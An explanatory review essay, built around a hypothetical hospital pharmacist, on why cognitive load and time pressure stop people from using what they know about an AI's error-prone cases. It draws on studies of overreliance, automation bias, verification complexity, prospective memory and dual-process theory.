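# Cognitive load and time pressure as barriers to using knowledge of an AI's errors

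## What it takes to act on knowledge of an AI's errors

Many people now work with an AI system that recommends a decision, such as a diagnosis, a drug dose or a label for an image, and leaves the final choice to them. These systems fail more on some kinds of cases than on others, and the people who use them often know which kinds. But people who are hurried or doing several things at once may still follow or dismiss the advice as if they didn't know this. The usual explanation is that using the knowledge takes effort, and busy people have little to spare, so they fall back on whatever is simplest.

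In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist reviews the doses that an AI suggests for about 400 patients a week, one dose per patient. The AI is right 92% of the time. A month ago the hospital told her that most of the errors involve patients with kidney disease, who often need smaller doses because their bodies clear many drugs slowly. Each week the AI gets 20 doses wrong among the 100 patients with kidney disease and 12 wrong among the other 300. It is four in the afternoon, the queue is long, and someone from a ward is calling. The next suggestion is for a 71-year-old woman whose kidney function is on the second page of her lab results.

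Real queues can be longer. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 1,215 prescriptions a week per community pharmacy in 2022, along with estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their time verifying medications.

### Five steps between knowing and acting

Before the hospital's warning can do this patient any good, the pharmacist has to get through five steps.

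1. She recalls the weak spot. With a phone call to keep in mind, a warning from last month may not come back to her.
2. She notices that this patient belongs to it. A hurried reader stops at the first page of the lab results.
3. She decides to check. That takes a couple of minutes, and with thirty patients waiting she may let the dose through even though she has remembered the warning.
4. She carries out the check, which means finding the kidney value and working out the dose afresh. An interruption or a slip in the arithmetic can spoil it.
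5. She overrides the advice. She must enter another dose, give a reason and perhaps ring the doctor, and if her own result is a little doubtful she may not think it worth the delay.

Small chances of failure at each step add up. If she managed each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, she would complete all five 77% of the time. At 80% per step, she would complete all five 33% of the time.

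Researchers have described similar chains of steps before. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides the work into detecting, understanding and correcting an error. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The paper also lists what can go wrong: the overseer may have too little time to see a cue or too little attention to pick it up, and intervening may take too much effort or too long. The pharmacist's difficulty starts a little earlier, because she has to recall something she heard a month ago at the right moment. Psychologists call this prospective memory. Their experiments on it don't involve AI advice, but they are the closest evidence on recalling and noticing.

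Alnajashi (2026), in *Differential contributions of working memory and inhibitory control to prospective memory detection*, had 84 adults judge which of two words had more letters. In one block they also had to watch for pairs that began with the same letter, an inconspicuous cue with an easy response. In another, the cue was an obvious change of font, but the response required a counting rule. People who were better at repeating digits backwards, a test of working memory, caught more of the inconspicuous cues (a standardised coefficient of 0.32) but were no better at applying the rule. This suggests that noticing the cue is the step most vulnerable to load. However, the result is a correlation between people, and Alnajashi did not put anyone under extra load. Meier and Zimmermann (2015), in *Loads and loads and loads*, did vary the load and found that more demanding ongoing work affected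 how well people remembered what they were supposed to do. People under load may therefore also forget what a warning says.

Both steps get much easier when the cue is hard to miss. *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance* explains that people can remember an intention without effortful monitoring when the cue is salient, when it is closely tied to the current task, or when the task itself directs attention to it. In *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, participants had a single distinctive target to respond to. Their accuracy averaged 93%, and the drop when their attention was divided came close to statistical significance but did not reach it. Both steps should therefore be much easier for the pharmacist if the kidney value appears in red beside the suggested dose than if it appears on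 page two.

### Reliance, and knowing where the AI fails

Reliance means following an AI's advice in what one does, whatever one says about trusting it. The two can come apart. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review cases of people who reported high trust and then chose to work manually, and of people who reported low trust and still leaned on poor automation, particularly under high workload. (Drnec and colleagues themselves use "reliance" more narrowly, for taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well.)

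Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Both occurred in the trial by Lester and colleagues, in which 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. For half of the bottles, they had help from an AI that was right 79% of the time. When the AI wrongly approved a misfilled bottle, pharmacists sometimes overrelied on it and missed the mistake. They caught it 76.7% of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict on each pill feature, and 83.3% of the time when they also saw its probabilities. Each percentage rests on only 30 decisions, so the difference between the displays is two decisions. Pharmacists also underrelied on the AI. When it rightly called for a rejection, those who saw only its verdicts accepted the wrong drug 8.2% of the time.

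Those pharmacists had the AI's output on each bottle, in some cases with its confidence. This differs from knowing an error region, which is a describable kind of case in which the AI errs much more often than elsewhere. The idea derives from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which defines an AI's error boundary as a function that marks, for every input, whether the AI's output is correct. The user has an approximate mental copy of this function, built from the features she can see. The paper calls a boundary parsimonious if it takes few features to describe, and stochastic if it separates errors from successes only imperfectly. The pharmacist's region is highly parsimonious, because it takes only one feature to describe (kidney disease, yes or no). It is also quite stochastic, because the AI is right for 80 of the 100 kidney patients. A patient's kidney disease is therefore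 a reason to check the dose, but not nearly enough to show that the dose is wrong.

Someone who knows only that the AI is right 92% of the time has to assume that every suggestion has the same 8% chance of being wrong. If she has time for 100 checks, she may as well choose them at random, and she would find about 8 errors. She would find 20 if she used those checks on the kidney patients.

Error regions of this sort occur in real systems. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of a pill-recognition AI's mistakes confused two drugs of the same colour and shape. This figure is not the error rate for look-alike pills, but it shows pharmacists where to look for errors. The study's 50 participants learned after each AI-assisted trial whether the AI had been right, and would have had to infer the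 pattern from that feedback. People seem to be poor at this. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) compared knowing an AI's overall accuracy with also knowing its accuracy on particular types of case. They recruited 225 online workers to sort hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds, and told everyone who had an AI's help that it was 90% accurate. In each task, the AI was only 40% accurate on one subgroup of cases and 20% accurate on another. One group of workers saw a notice on every case from these subgroups describing how the AI did on that type of case. These workers didn't have to remember the AI's weaknesses or recognize when they applied,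 and they had no deadline or second task. Even so, the notices clearly improved accuracy on only one of the six subgroups, a pair of woodpecker species.

The notices made no significant difference on the hotel reviews, which is puzzling. The only answers were "truthful" and "deceptive", so anyone who reversed an AI that is right 20% of the time would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People can fail at this last step without any pressure, so an experiment on load or deadlines needs an unhurried comparison group to show that pressure caused the failure.

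### Three kinds of burden

When the pharmacist says she was too busy, she could mean that the case was hard, because the patient is on dialysis and takes nine drugs. She could also mean that she had other tasks at the same time, such as the phone call, or that she had only ninety seconds. Hard cases and simultaneous tasks both impose cognitive load, the demand that current tasks place on limited attention and working memory. A time limit creates time pressure, which is having less time than one would otherwise take.

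Experimenters make a case harder by adding information to weigh. To occupy people's minds with something else, they ask them to memorise a string of digits and repeat it after the decision, or they add a second task, such as responding to tones. The review *How important is importance for prospective memory?* lists a harder main task, an added task and even a third task among the ways of loading people in the laboratory. To create time pressure, experimenters use a countdown, a short display or a required pace. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, 28 participants worked both with and without a time limit. The average weight they put on the advice rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it, where 0 means keeping to one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. The study did not compare people who knew of a weak spot in the AI with people who did not.

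To check whether they have induced cognitive load or time pressure, researchers use response times, performance on the second task, and questionnaires. In the best-known questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, participants separately rate mental demand, time demand, effort and other factors. Either a deadline or a second task can raise the combined score, so it can't show which burden was present. Each manipulation can also introduce the other burden. A second task takes up time unless the experimenter allows extra, and a visible countdown gives participants one more thing to monitor.

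*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that AI help always reduced effort in its tasks but did not always save time, and that the tasks felt shorter because they were easier. A pharmacist may therefore misjudge how long her checks take.

### The argument from scarce effort

Set out in premises, the usual explanation looks like this.

Premise 1: Acting on knowledge of an error region takes effort.

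Premise 2: Cognitive load and deadlines make effort scarce.

The third premise is that people who have little effort to spare use a default response, which is whatever they do with AI advice when they don't check it.

Premise 4: Knowing the error region does not by itself change that default.

Conclusion: Under load or a deadline, people who know the error region treat cases inside it much as they treat all the others.

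Premise 1 is plausible for the check itself. The eye-tracking study *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* found that displaying the AI's uncertainty made pharmacists look longer at the picture of the pills, mainly when the advice was unhelpful. The memory experiments suggest that whether the premise holds for recalling and noticing depends on the cue.

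Premise 2 conflates two claims, because a deadline takes away time, but a person short of time can sometimes work harder. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, states the standard view that time pressure and complexity push people towards simplifying strategies. It also reports that acute stress can sharpen clinicians' attention if they judge their resources sufficient, but tends to impair working memory and recall if they do not.

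Premise 3 usually rests on dual-process theory, which separates fast, low-effort judgment from slow judgment that needs working memory. The premise does not specify what the default is. For the pharmacist, it is presumably to accept, since accepting takes one click. In other settings, people may keep their own answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats processing AI advice as a burden in itself and cites research in which people took less advice as that burden grew. A default also need not come from a general shortage of effort. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention to other tasks, which researchers have found when people were multitasking but not when monitoring was their only task.

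The conclusion depends most heavily on Premise 4, which is also the easiest to overlook. Suppose the pharmacist has trained herself so well that she automatically checks the dosing table when she sees the words "kidney disease". Checking is then her default for those patients, and she may still do so on a busy afternoon. Experiments could test whether ordinary knowledge, such as a memo provides, ever works like this by giving people the knowledge and then putting them under cognitive load.

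### Less checking, or less selective checking

Without Premise 4, the argument predicts only that busy people check less. They could still make their fewer checks where the AI tends to be wrong. Selectivity measures how much more often a person checks or overrides the AI inside its error region than outside it. The table compares one quiet week for the invented pharmacist with two possible busy ones.

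| Week | Kidney patients checked (of 100) | Other patients checked (of 300) | All checks | Gap between the two checking rates | Wrong kidney doses caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90 | 90 | 180 | 60 points | 18 |
| Busy, still selective | 70 | 30 | 100 | 60 points | 14 |
| Busy, no longer selective | 25 | 75 | 100 | 0 points | 5 |

(The last column assumes that every check on a wrong dose exposes it, and that the pharmacist has no other clue about which kidney patients are at risk.) She makes 100 checks in both busy weeks, so the number of checks doesn't show whether she is using what the hospital told her. She misses nine more wrong doses in the week when she checks as if she had never heard it.

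Signal detection theory formalizes this distinction, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to decisions made with AI. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, how much evidence she wants before she acts. If kidney disease counts as the signal and a check as the response, her sensitivity is 1.81 in both the quiet week and the selective busy week, and only her criterion changes. In the remaining week, her sensitivity is zero. Measured as a ratio, however, her selectivity rises from 3 in the quiet week to 7 in the selective busy one, so a study that reports ratios could suggest that pressure made people more discerning when it had only raised their criterion.

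Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a parallel separation for following advice. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when its answer differs from her own. They then compare three expected scores. R belongs to an ideal decision-maker who always picks the better bet of the two answers, Rm to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, and B to the real person. R − Rm is the price of following the AI too much or too little overall. Rm − B is the price of following it on the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the most that combining human and AI could gain over the better of the two alone.)

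In the pathology study, average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under a time limit. An average like this measures only how much people rely on the AI, so it would be consistent with either of the pharmacist's busy weeks.

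## The effort of checking and when skipping it is reasonable

The argument from scarce effort assumes that acting on knowledge of an error region takes effort. If so, a busy person who skips a check may have remembered the AI's weak spot and decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice like this rather than an inevitable product of the way people think. On their account, people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the benefits and drawbacks of doing a task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against those of simply going along with the AI. The drawbacks include effort and time, and the benefits include money and whatever else depends on a right answer.

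### A rule for when to check

A stripped-down version of this account fits on one line. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > t × w

Here p is the chance that the AI's advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L is the loss from an uncaught error, t is the number of seconds the check takes, and w is the value of a second. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average, and the right side is the value of the time it takes.

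For the hospital pharmacist, let L, the loss from an uncaught error, be 100 in arbitrary units that also measure the value of her time. She can check a dose in 40 seconds by comparing the kidney value with a dosing table. The 71-year-old woman takes a drug that the kidneys clear, so the chance that her dose is wrong is 0.30, above the average of 0.20 for kidney patients. In a quiet hour, the pharmacist's checks catch 80% of errors and a second of her time is worth 0.2. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 and takes time worth 40 × 0.2 = 8, so she should make it. The next patient has healthy kidneys and a routine prescription, with p = 0.02. Checking his dose would take the same time but prevent an expected loss of only 1.6, so she should skip it.

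At four in the afternoon, with someone on the phone and thirty patients waiting, the pharmacist would miss half of the errors she checked for (d = 0.5), and each second is worth 0.5. The check on the woman with kidney disease now prevents a loss of 15 but takes time worth 20, so she should skip it even if she remembers the hospital's warning.

Load makes the time a check takes more valuable and reduces the loss the check can be expected to prevent. In this example, neither change alone would justify skipping the check. If only her time had become more valuable, the check would prevent an expected loss of 24 and take time worth 20. If only her checking had become less reliable, the figures would be 15 and 8. The smallest chance of error that justifies a check is t × w / (d × L). This rises from 0.10 in the quiet hour to 0.40 in the busy one, because the value of the time has risen by a factor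 of 2.5 and the expected loss prevented has fallen by a factor of 1.6.

When the threshold is 0.40, the pharmacist checks neither patient. She treats the woman with kidney disease like everyone else, as the argument from scarce effort predicts, and her selectivity is zero, even though she has used everything the hospital told her. It would be much harder to defend a busy week in which she checked a quarter of each group, 25 of the 100 kidney patients and 75 of the 300 others. The AI errs five times as often on the kidney patients, so spreading the checks evenly makes sense only if a check on a kidney patient takes five times as long or is a fifth as likely to catch an error.

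The rule also leaves out the errors that a hurried check introduces, such as changing a correct dose. Counting them would further strengthen the case for skipping the check.

### When skipping is a mistake

A person can wrongly skip a check because they have one of the quantities wrong. Suppose the pharmacist considers only the AI's overall error rate, 8%. In the quiet hour, a check then seems to prevent a loss of 0.08 × 0.8 × 100 = 6.4 at a cost of 8, so she skips the check for every patient, including the woman with kidney disease. If she knew that the woman's case fell in the AI's error region, she would see that checking it was worth the 40 seconds.

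The pharmacist can also easily set L too low, because she feels the delay herself while the patient suffers the error. In the busy hour, the check becomes worthwhile again once L exceeds about 133. For a drug whose overdose could kill, L might be 1,000. A check would then prevent a loss of 150 for an effort of 20, so no ordinary rush would justify skipping it.

She may also skip the check because the warning never came to mind, not because she weighed the effort against the risk. The outcome that afternoon is the same either way. But with the dangerous drug, or the next morning when the queue had gone, she would go back to checking only if she had been weighing the two. An experiment that only counts skipped checks can't distinguish these reasons for skipping. It would have to vary the stakes or the error rate while participants were under load.

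The rule also compares checking now with never checking, so it leaves out the option of checking later. If the prescription can safely wait until five o'clock, when a second is worth 0.2 again, checking the dose then is better than either checking it or accepting it at four.

A choice that is right for the pharmacist may still reflect a bad decision by the hospital. In the quiet hour, she checks a patient like this, and the expected loss is 14, made up of 6 on average from errors she misses and 8 from the time and effort of checking. In the busy hour, she skips the check and the expected loss is 30. The rush adds 16 to the expected loss per patient of this kind, although she chooses correctly both times. The hospital could compare that with the cost of employing another pharmacist.

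### What people did in the mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was, and they spread its errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that nobody would notice a pattern. Participants got feedback during practice, when the AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes. They therefore knew that it could err, but had no way to predict on which mazes. The experiments had no deadline or second task.

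Some participants saw only the exit that the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the route. The highlighting made no detectable difference to overreliance in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares), but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50), with an estimated effect of 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). These estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes, but the interval there ran from −0.31 to 2.08, and they counted a difference as notable only if its interval excluded zero.

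People also overrelied more when the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right") than when it highlighted the route, by about 1.63 in both medium and hard mazes. The written route was no better than none at all. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. By contrast, the online workers in the study by Cabrera and colleagues often gained nothing from learning that the AI was usually wrong on a type of case. A blue line shows that this particular answer is wrong, so people can override it without guessing.

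These results fit the cost-benefit account, but most of them also fit a simpler explanation, which is that some people tried to check and failed. The researchers chose easy mazes that all six people in a pretest had solved, and harder ones that at least one of the six had failed. Someone who accepted a wrong exit from a hard maze may have got lost while tracing the path. Highlighting the route makes a check both quicker and more likely to succeed, and we can't tell from overreliance alone which of these changes mattered.

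Varying the bonus is a better test of whether overreliance is a choice, because it changes neither the maze nor the route. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for one cent each in one half of the session and 50 cents each in the other. They overrelied less at 50 cents (0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). At least some of the overreliance at one cent must therefore have come from people not making an effort they could have made.

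Still, multiplying the bonus by fifty seems to have had a smaller effect than highlighting the route, which had an estimated effect of 2.47 in the same experiment. If L had consisted only of the bonus, the increase should have made almost every feasible check worthwhile. Perhaps participants already wanted to get the mazes right (a few said they enjoyed them), or perhaps some mazes were too hard for them at any pay.

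The fifth experiment measured how much people would give up for an easier check. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning less with the route shown as well. The smaller sum changed after each choice to find the point where the two offers seemed equally good. In medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, or slightly less than two cents. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones.

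So people rely on an AI less when checking it takes little effort, partly by choice. But Vasconcelos and colleagues varied that effort by changing the maze or the explanation. Applying their results to the pharmacist's phone call requires assuming that being busy affects people through the same calculation.

### Verification complexity

Checks in hospital software vary in difficulty, much as they do in the mazes. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed research on automation bias, the use of an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing information. They found that it also occurs in single tasks, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where verification complexity is high. The prevailing view in human factors research had been that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

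Verification complexity is how complicated it is to check that the automation is working correctly. It is low if the pharmacist can compare one kidney value with one line of a table, and high if she must also allow for the patient's weight and dialysis schedule and for interactions among nine drugs. High verification complexity raises t and probably lowers d, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Lyell and Coiera conclude that automation bias seems to be associated with the cognitive load of a decision and not with multitasking alone. They also warn that few of the studies tested for the bias statistically against a control condition.

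In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients, using simulated software. Each patient's list contained one clearly wrong prescription, such as a dangerous dose. For three patients, the software raised an alert about the wrong prescription. For another three, it missed the wrong prescription and raised a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three, which served as the control, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this.

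The experiment also varied the burden on the students. Simple cases had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and complex cases had seventeen, including eight medicines. Some simple cases included an interruption, in which the student had to find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose.

The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference. They gave only this general warning, without saying what kinds of error the software would catch or miss.

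| Case | Missed the wrong prescription with no alerts | Missed it with correct alerts | Missed it with wrong alerts | Withheld a safe medicine after a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Students did far worse with wrong alerts than with none, despite the warning. But neither the interruption nor the complexity made them significantly more prone to automation bias. At face value, this is evidence against the idea that cognitive load makes people rely on software.

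It is weak evidence against it, though. Complex cases were meant to be harder, yet without alerts students missed about as many wrong prescriptions in the simple ones. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the two levels may not have differed enough. The interruption was also mild, since half-finished orders stayed on the screen and students had plenty of time to pick up where they had left off. And a false alert concerned a single medicine and gave direct access to its entry in the reference, so the extra medicines in a complex case probably added little to the cost of checking that alert. (They should have added more to the cost of finding an error without an alert, but students didn't miss more of those either.)

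The high error rates also do not show that the students were unreasonable. No real patient could come to harm, and the students received two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part. The researchers asked them to take as much care as they would with a real patient, but L may have been small for a student with little at stake.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when they had incorrect alerts than when they had no alerts, in both simple and complex cases. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the references also made more errors. This is a correlation, since nobody was assigned to spend less time on them, but it fits the idea that the alerts replaced some of the checking people would otherwise have done.

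Opening the reference doesn't guarantee that someone will catch the error, either. The 2017 paper on prescribing cites experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. For such people, d is well below 1 even without extra load, and a reminder to check would help them less than it seems.

### When the case itself is hard

Hard cases can increase overreliance even when skipping a check saves no time. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, analysed data from 34 people who had to recognise objects in noisy images. Participants had six seconds to pick one of four answers, then saw the image again with the AI's answer and had another six seconds to make a final choice. The AI was right on 80% of the images at each of three levels of difficulty,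 so participants could not use difficulty to predict its errors. They also got no other description of its weaknesses.

An image that is hard for one person may be easy for another, so Zhang and colleagues used electrical activity recorded from the scalp to sort each person's decisions into high and low workload. When the AI was wrong, people's odds of keeping their own correct answer were about a tenth as high under high workload (odds ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). They were not significantly better at accepting the AI's correct answers under high workload. People with the AI's help were more accurate than people or the AI alone on low-workload images, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload images.

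People had good reason to rely somewhat more on the AI for hard images, because their own first answers were much less accurate there than the AI's. But following the AI more should have led them to make more correct switches as well as more wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues infer that participants became more willing to switch and more erratic about when they switched.

The tenfold drop probably overstates the change in people's behavior. When the person and the AI gave different wrong answers, switching to the AI's answer counted as overreliance, but sticking with the first answer didn't count. Hard images produce more wrong first answers, so the score falls even if people switch just as often. For example, suppose people switch in 30% of the cases where the AI is wrong and disagrees with them. If their first answer is right in 90% of those cases on easy images and 50% on hard ones, the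 measured odds of sticking rather than switching fall from 2.1 to about 1.2, a ratio of 0.56. The reported ratio of 0.10 is much lower, so difficulty most likely did affect how often people switched.

Participants had a fixed six seconds for each answer, so they couldn't save time by not looking again. The problem is more likely that a second look at a very noisy picture reveals little, which means a low d in the rule. The AI's explanations didn't help because they were heatmaps of the image regions that had influenced its answer, and those regions often look sensible even when the answer is wrong. A heatmap over a blurred chair usually doesn't expose the error the way a highlighted route through a maze does. Likewise, extra time would help the pharmacist with a difficult patient only if she could use it to make a better check.

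### Misjudging the price

People who weigh the effort of checking sensibly can still decide badly if they misjudge how much effort a check takes. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, half of them with access to the chatbot Gemini. A small motor on the shoulder or upper arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button each time. Slower presses indicate that the main task is taking more attention.

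Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the AI's help, even excluding the time they spent typing, yet they rated their workload and the task's difficulty about the same. They were still 6.9% slower on the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use the chatbot. Their quiz scores were almost identical, 3.22 out of 4 after working with the AI and 3.23 after working without it, but so many students did well that any benefit would have been hard to detect.

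White and colleagues attribute the extra load to a second task, because students had to manage the chatbot and compare its explanations with their own reading. Some students said they made this comparison on complex programs but accepted the AI's explanations on simple ones. If White and colleagues are right, working with an AI uses up some of the attention needed to check it. But they didn't measure checking separately, so the load may equally have come from writing prompts or looking back and forth between screens. They also didn't tell students where Gemini tends to err.

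People misjudge time as well as load. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, 401 people predicted how long 24 short tasks would take, and 836 did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. People expected the AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task on average. Tasks with AI help took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted, and only three of the 24 were significantly faster with the AI than without it. On a logic puzzle, people expected the AI to save more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone. They had to work through long answers that were hard to follow.

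Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average. The pharmacist may therefore have a fair idea of how long it takes to compare a kidney value with a table. She is more likely to be wrong about a check that consists of questioning the AI or reading its explanation. (The experiment doesn't show how long it takes to catch an AI's mistake, because participants had no known weak spot to watch for and the analysis excluded wrong answers.)

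An AI may also distort a person's estimate of p, the chance of error. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and less burdened, even in cases where they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A clinician who judges the chance of error by how confident she feels will underestimate it when the AI has misled her.

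These misjudgments matter more when the decision is close. In the quiet hour, the check on the woman with kidney disease is worth making if it takes less than two minutes, so the pharmacist can be badly wrong about the time and still choose correctly. In the busy hour, the limit is 30 seconds and the check takes 40, so underestimating the time by just over 10 seconds could lead the pharmacist to make a check that isn't worthwhile.

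## The dual-process explanation and its critics

The third premise of the argument from scarce effort is that people with little effort to spare use a default response. This covers people who never consider making a check, as well as people like the pharmacist who considers one but misjudges how long it takes. The premise usually rests on dual-process theory, which psychologists have debated for decades.

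### Which answer comes first

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend what they call a default-interventionist version of the theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman also holds. In this version, a fast process automatically produces an answer, and the person gives that answer unless slower reasoning intervenes. Intervening takes working memory, because the person has to hold back the first answer while working out an alternative. Cognitive load and deadlines make this harder, so the first answer is more likely to stand.

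Dual-process theory doesn't specify whether a person's fast answer will be her own or the AI's. If a suggested dose is already on the screen when a pharmacist opens the case, it may become her fast answer, and load should make her overrely on the AI. If she has worked out a dose before seeing the suggestion (as some designs, known as cognitive forcing, require), the fast answer is her own, and load should make her underrely on the AI. An experienced pharmacist might also have an immediate sense of the right dose while looking at the AI's. Shaw and Nave treat the AI as a "System 3" alongside fast and slow thinking, but a busy person would still end up with either her own answer or the AI's.

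Timing alone doesn't identify the default either. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues on noisy images, people chose an answer before they saw the AI's, yet under high workload they were much worse at keeping their own answer when it was right. Perhaps they weren't very sure what they had seen after only a glimpse of a blurred object. Evans and Stanovich report that people who are confident in a first answer are less likely to rethink it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The default may therefore be whichever answer feels more certain.

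The premise that load pushes people towards a default response fits overreliance and underreliance equally well if researchers identify the default only after seeing the results. To test it, they would first have to find out what people do with the advice when they have no chance to think, and then see whether load moves them towards that response.

### Does load block the correction?

De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, tested the claim about working memory on 308 psychology students, without any AI advice. The students judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. In four of the eight problems, logic conflicted with belief. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, which contradicts what people believe. In the other four, logic and belief agreed. In one of these, the conclusion was that hamburgers are fruit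 because both can be eaten, which is both invalid and unbelievable. De Neys instructed the students to take the premises as true and accept only conclusions that followed from them, so they knew which rule to apply.

Before each problem, two groups of students saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 0.85 seconds and had to reproduce it after answering. One group saw an easy row of three dots and the other saw a more complex pattern of four. A third group had no dots to remember. On problems where logic and belief conflicted, students with the complex pattern scored lower than those with no dots. Scores were 13% lower among students with high working-memory capacity, 16% lower in the middle group and 22% lower among those with low capacity, but the differences between these drops were not statistically significant. The dots had no detectable effect on problems where logic and belief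 agreed.

This is hard to explain if load simply made students guess more often. If they normally solved 90% of the problems without a conflict, and load made them guess on a random 30% of all problems and get half of those guesses right, their score on the problems without a conflict would fall to 78%. Load seems to have interfered specifically with setting aside a believable answer. Evans and Stanovich cite a similar result for time pressure, which made people less logical and more inclined to go by their beliefs.

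A single type of process could also produce the effect. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that people have one system with many rules, and that they use less demanding rules when load or a deadline prevents them from using the demanding ones. Evans and Stanovich reply that brain imaging shows different areas are active during intuitive and reasoned answers, and that only reasoned answers tend to correlate with cognitive ability. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that their model looks much like a single-process one.

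Both sides of this dispute expect busy people to do something easier, so the third premise doesn't depend on which side is right. It does depend on how often people take the easier option. De Neys's students solved fewer of the conflict problems under load, but the drop was 13% to 22%, so many of them still applied the rule. They also had to resist lifelong beliefs. The pharmacist has no such belief about a particular dose, but does have an AI that is right 92% of the time and a button that accepts its suggestion.

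### The claim that people first believe what they read

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) follow Spinoza in proposing that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a second, effortful step. Descartes held that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, a pharmacist who reads "50 mg" has already accepted that dose, and a phone call at that moment may stop her from rejecting it.

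Gilbert and colleagues compare the Spinozan mind to a library that labels only its fiction. A newly arrived novel has no label, so readers take it for fact until a librarian labels it. Interrupting the librarian should therefore lead readers to mistake fiction for fact, but not the reverse.

In their first experiment, 35 students read statements about invented words, such as that a twyrin is a doctor. After most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and the students had to interrupt their thinking to press a button. In the second experiment, 20 students saw smiling men and learned whether each man's happiness was true or false. The interrupting task was to judge the pitch of a tone. Both experiments ended with a memory test.

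| Material | True items identified, no interruption | True items identified, interrupted | False items identified, no interruption | False items identified, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 55% | 58% | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | 60% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

As Gilbert and colleagues predicted, interruptions harmed memory only for false items. With the invented words, students mistook 33% of the interrupted false statements for true ones, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted false statements.

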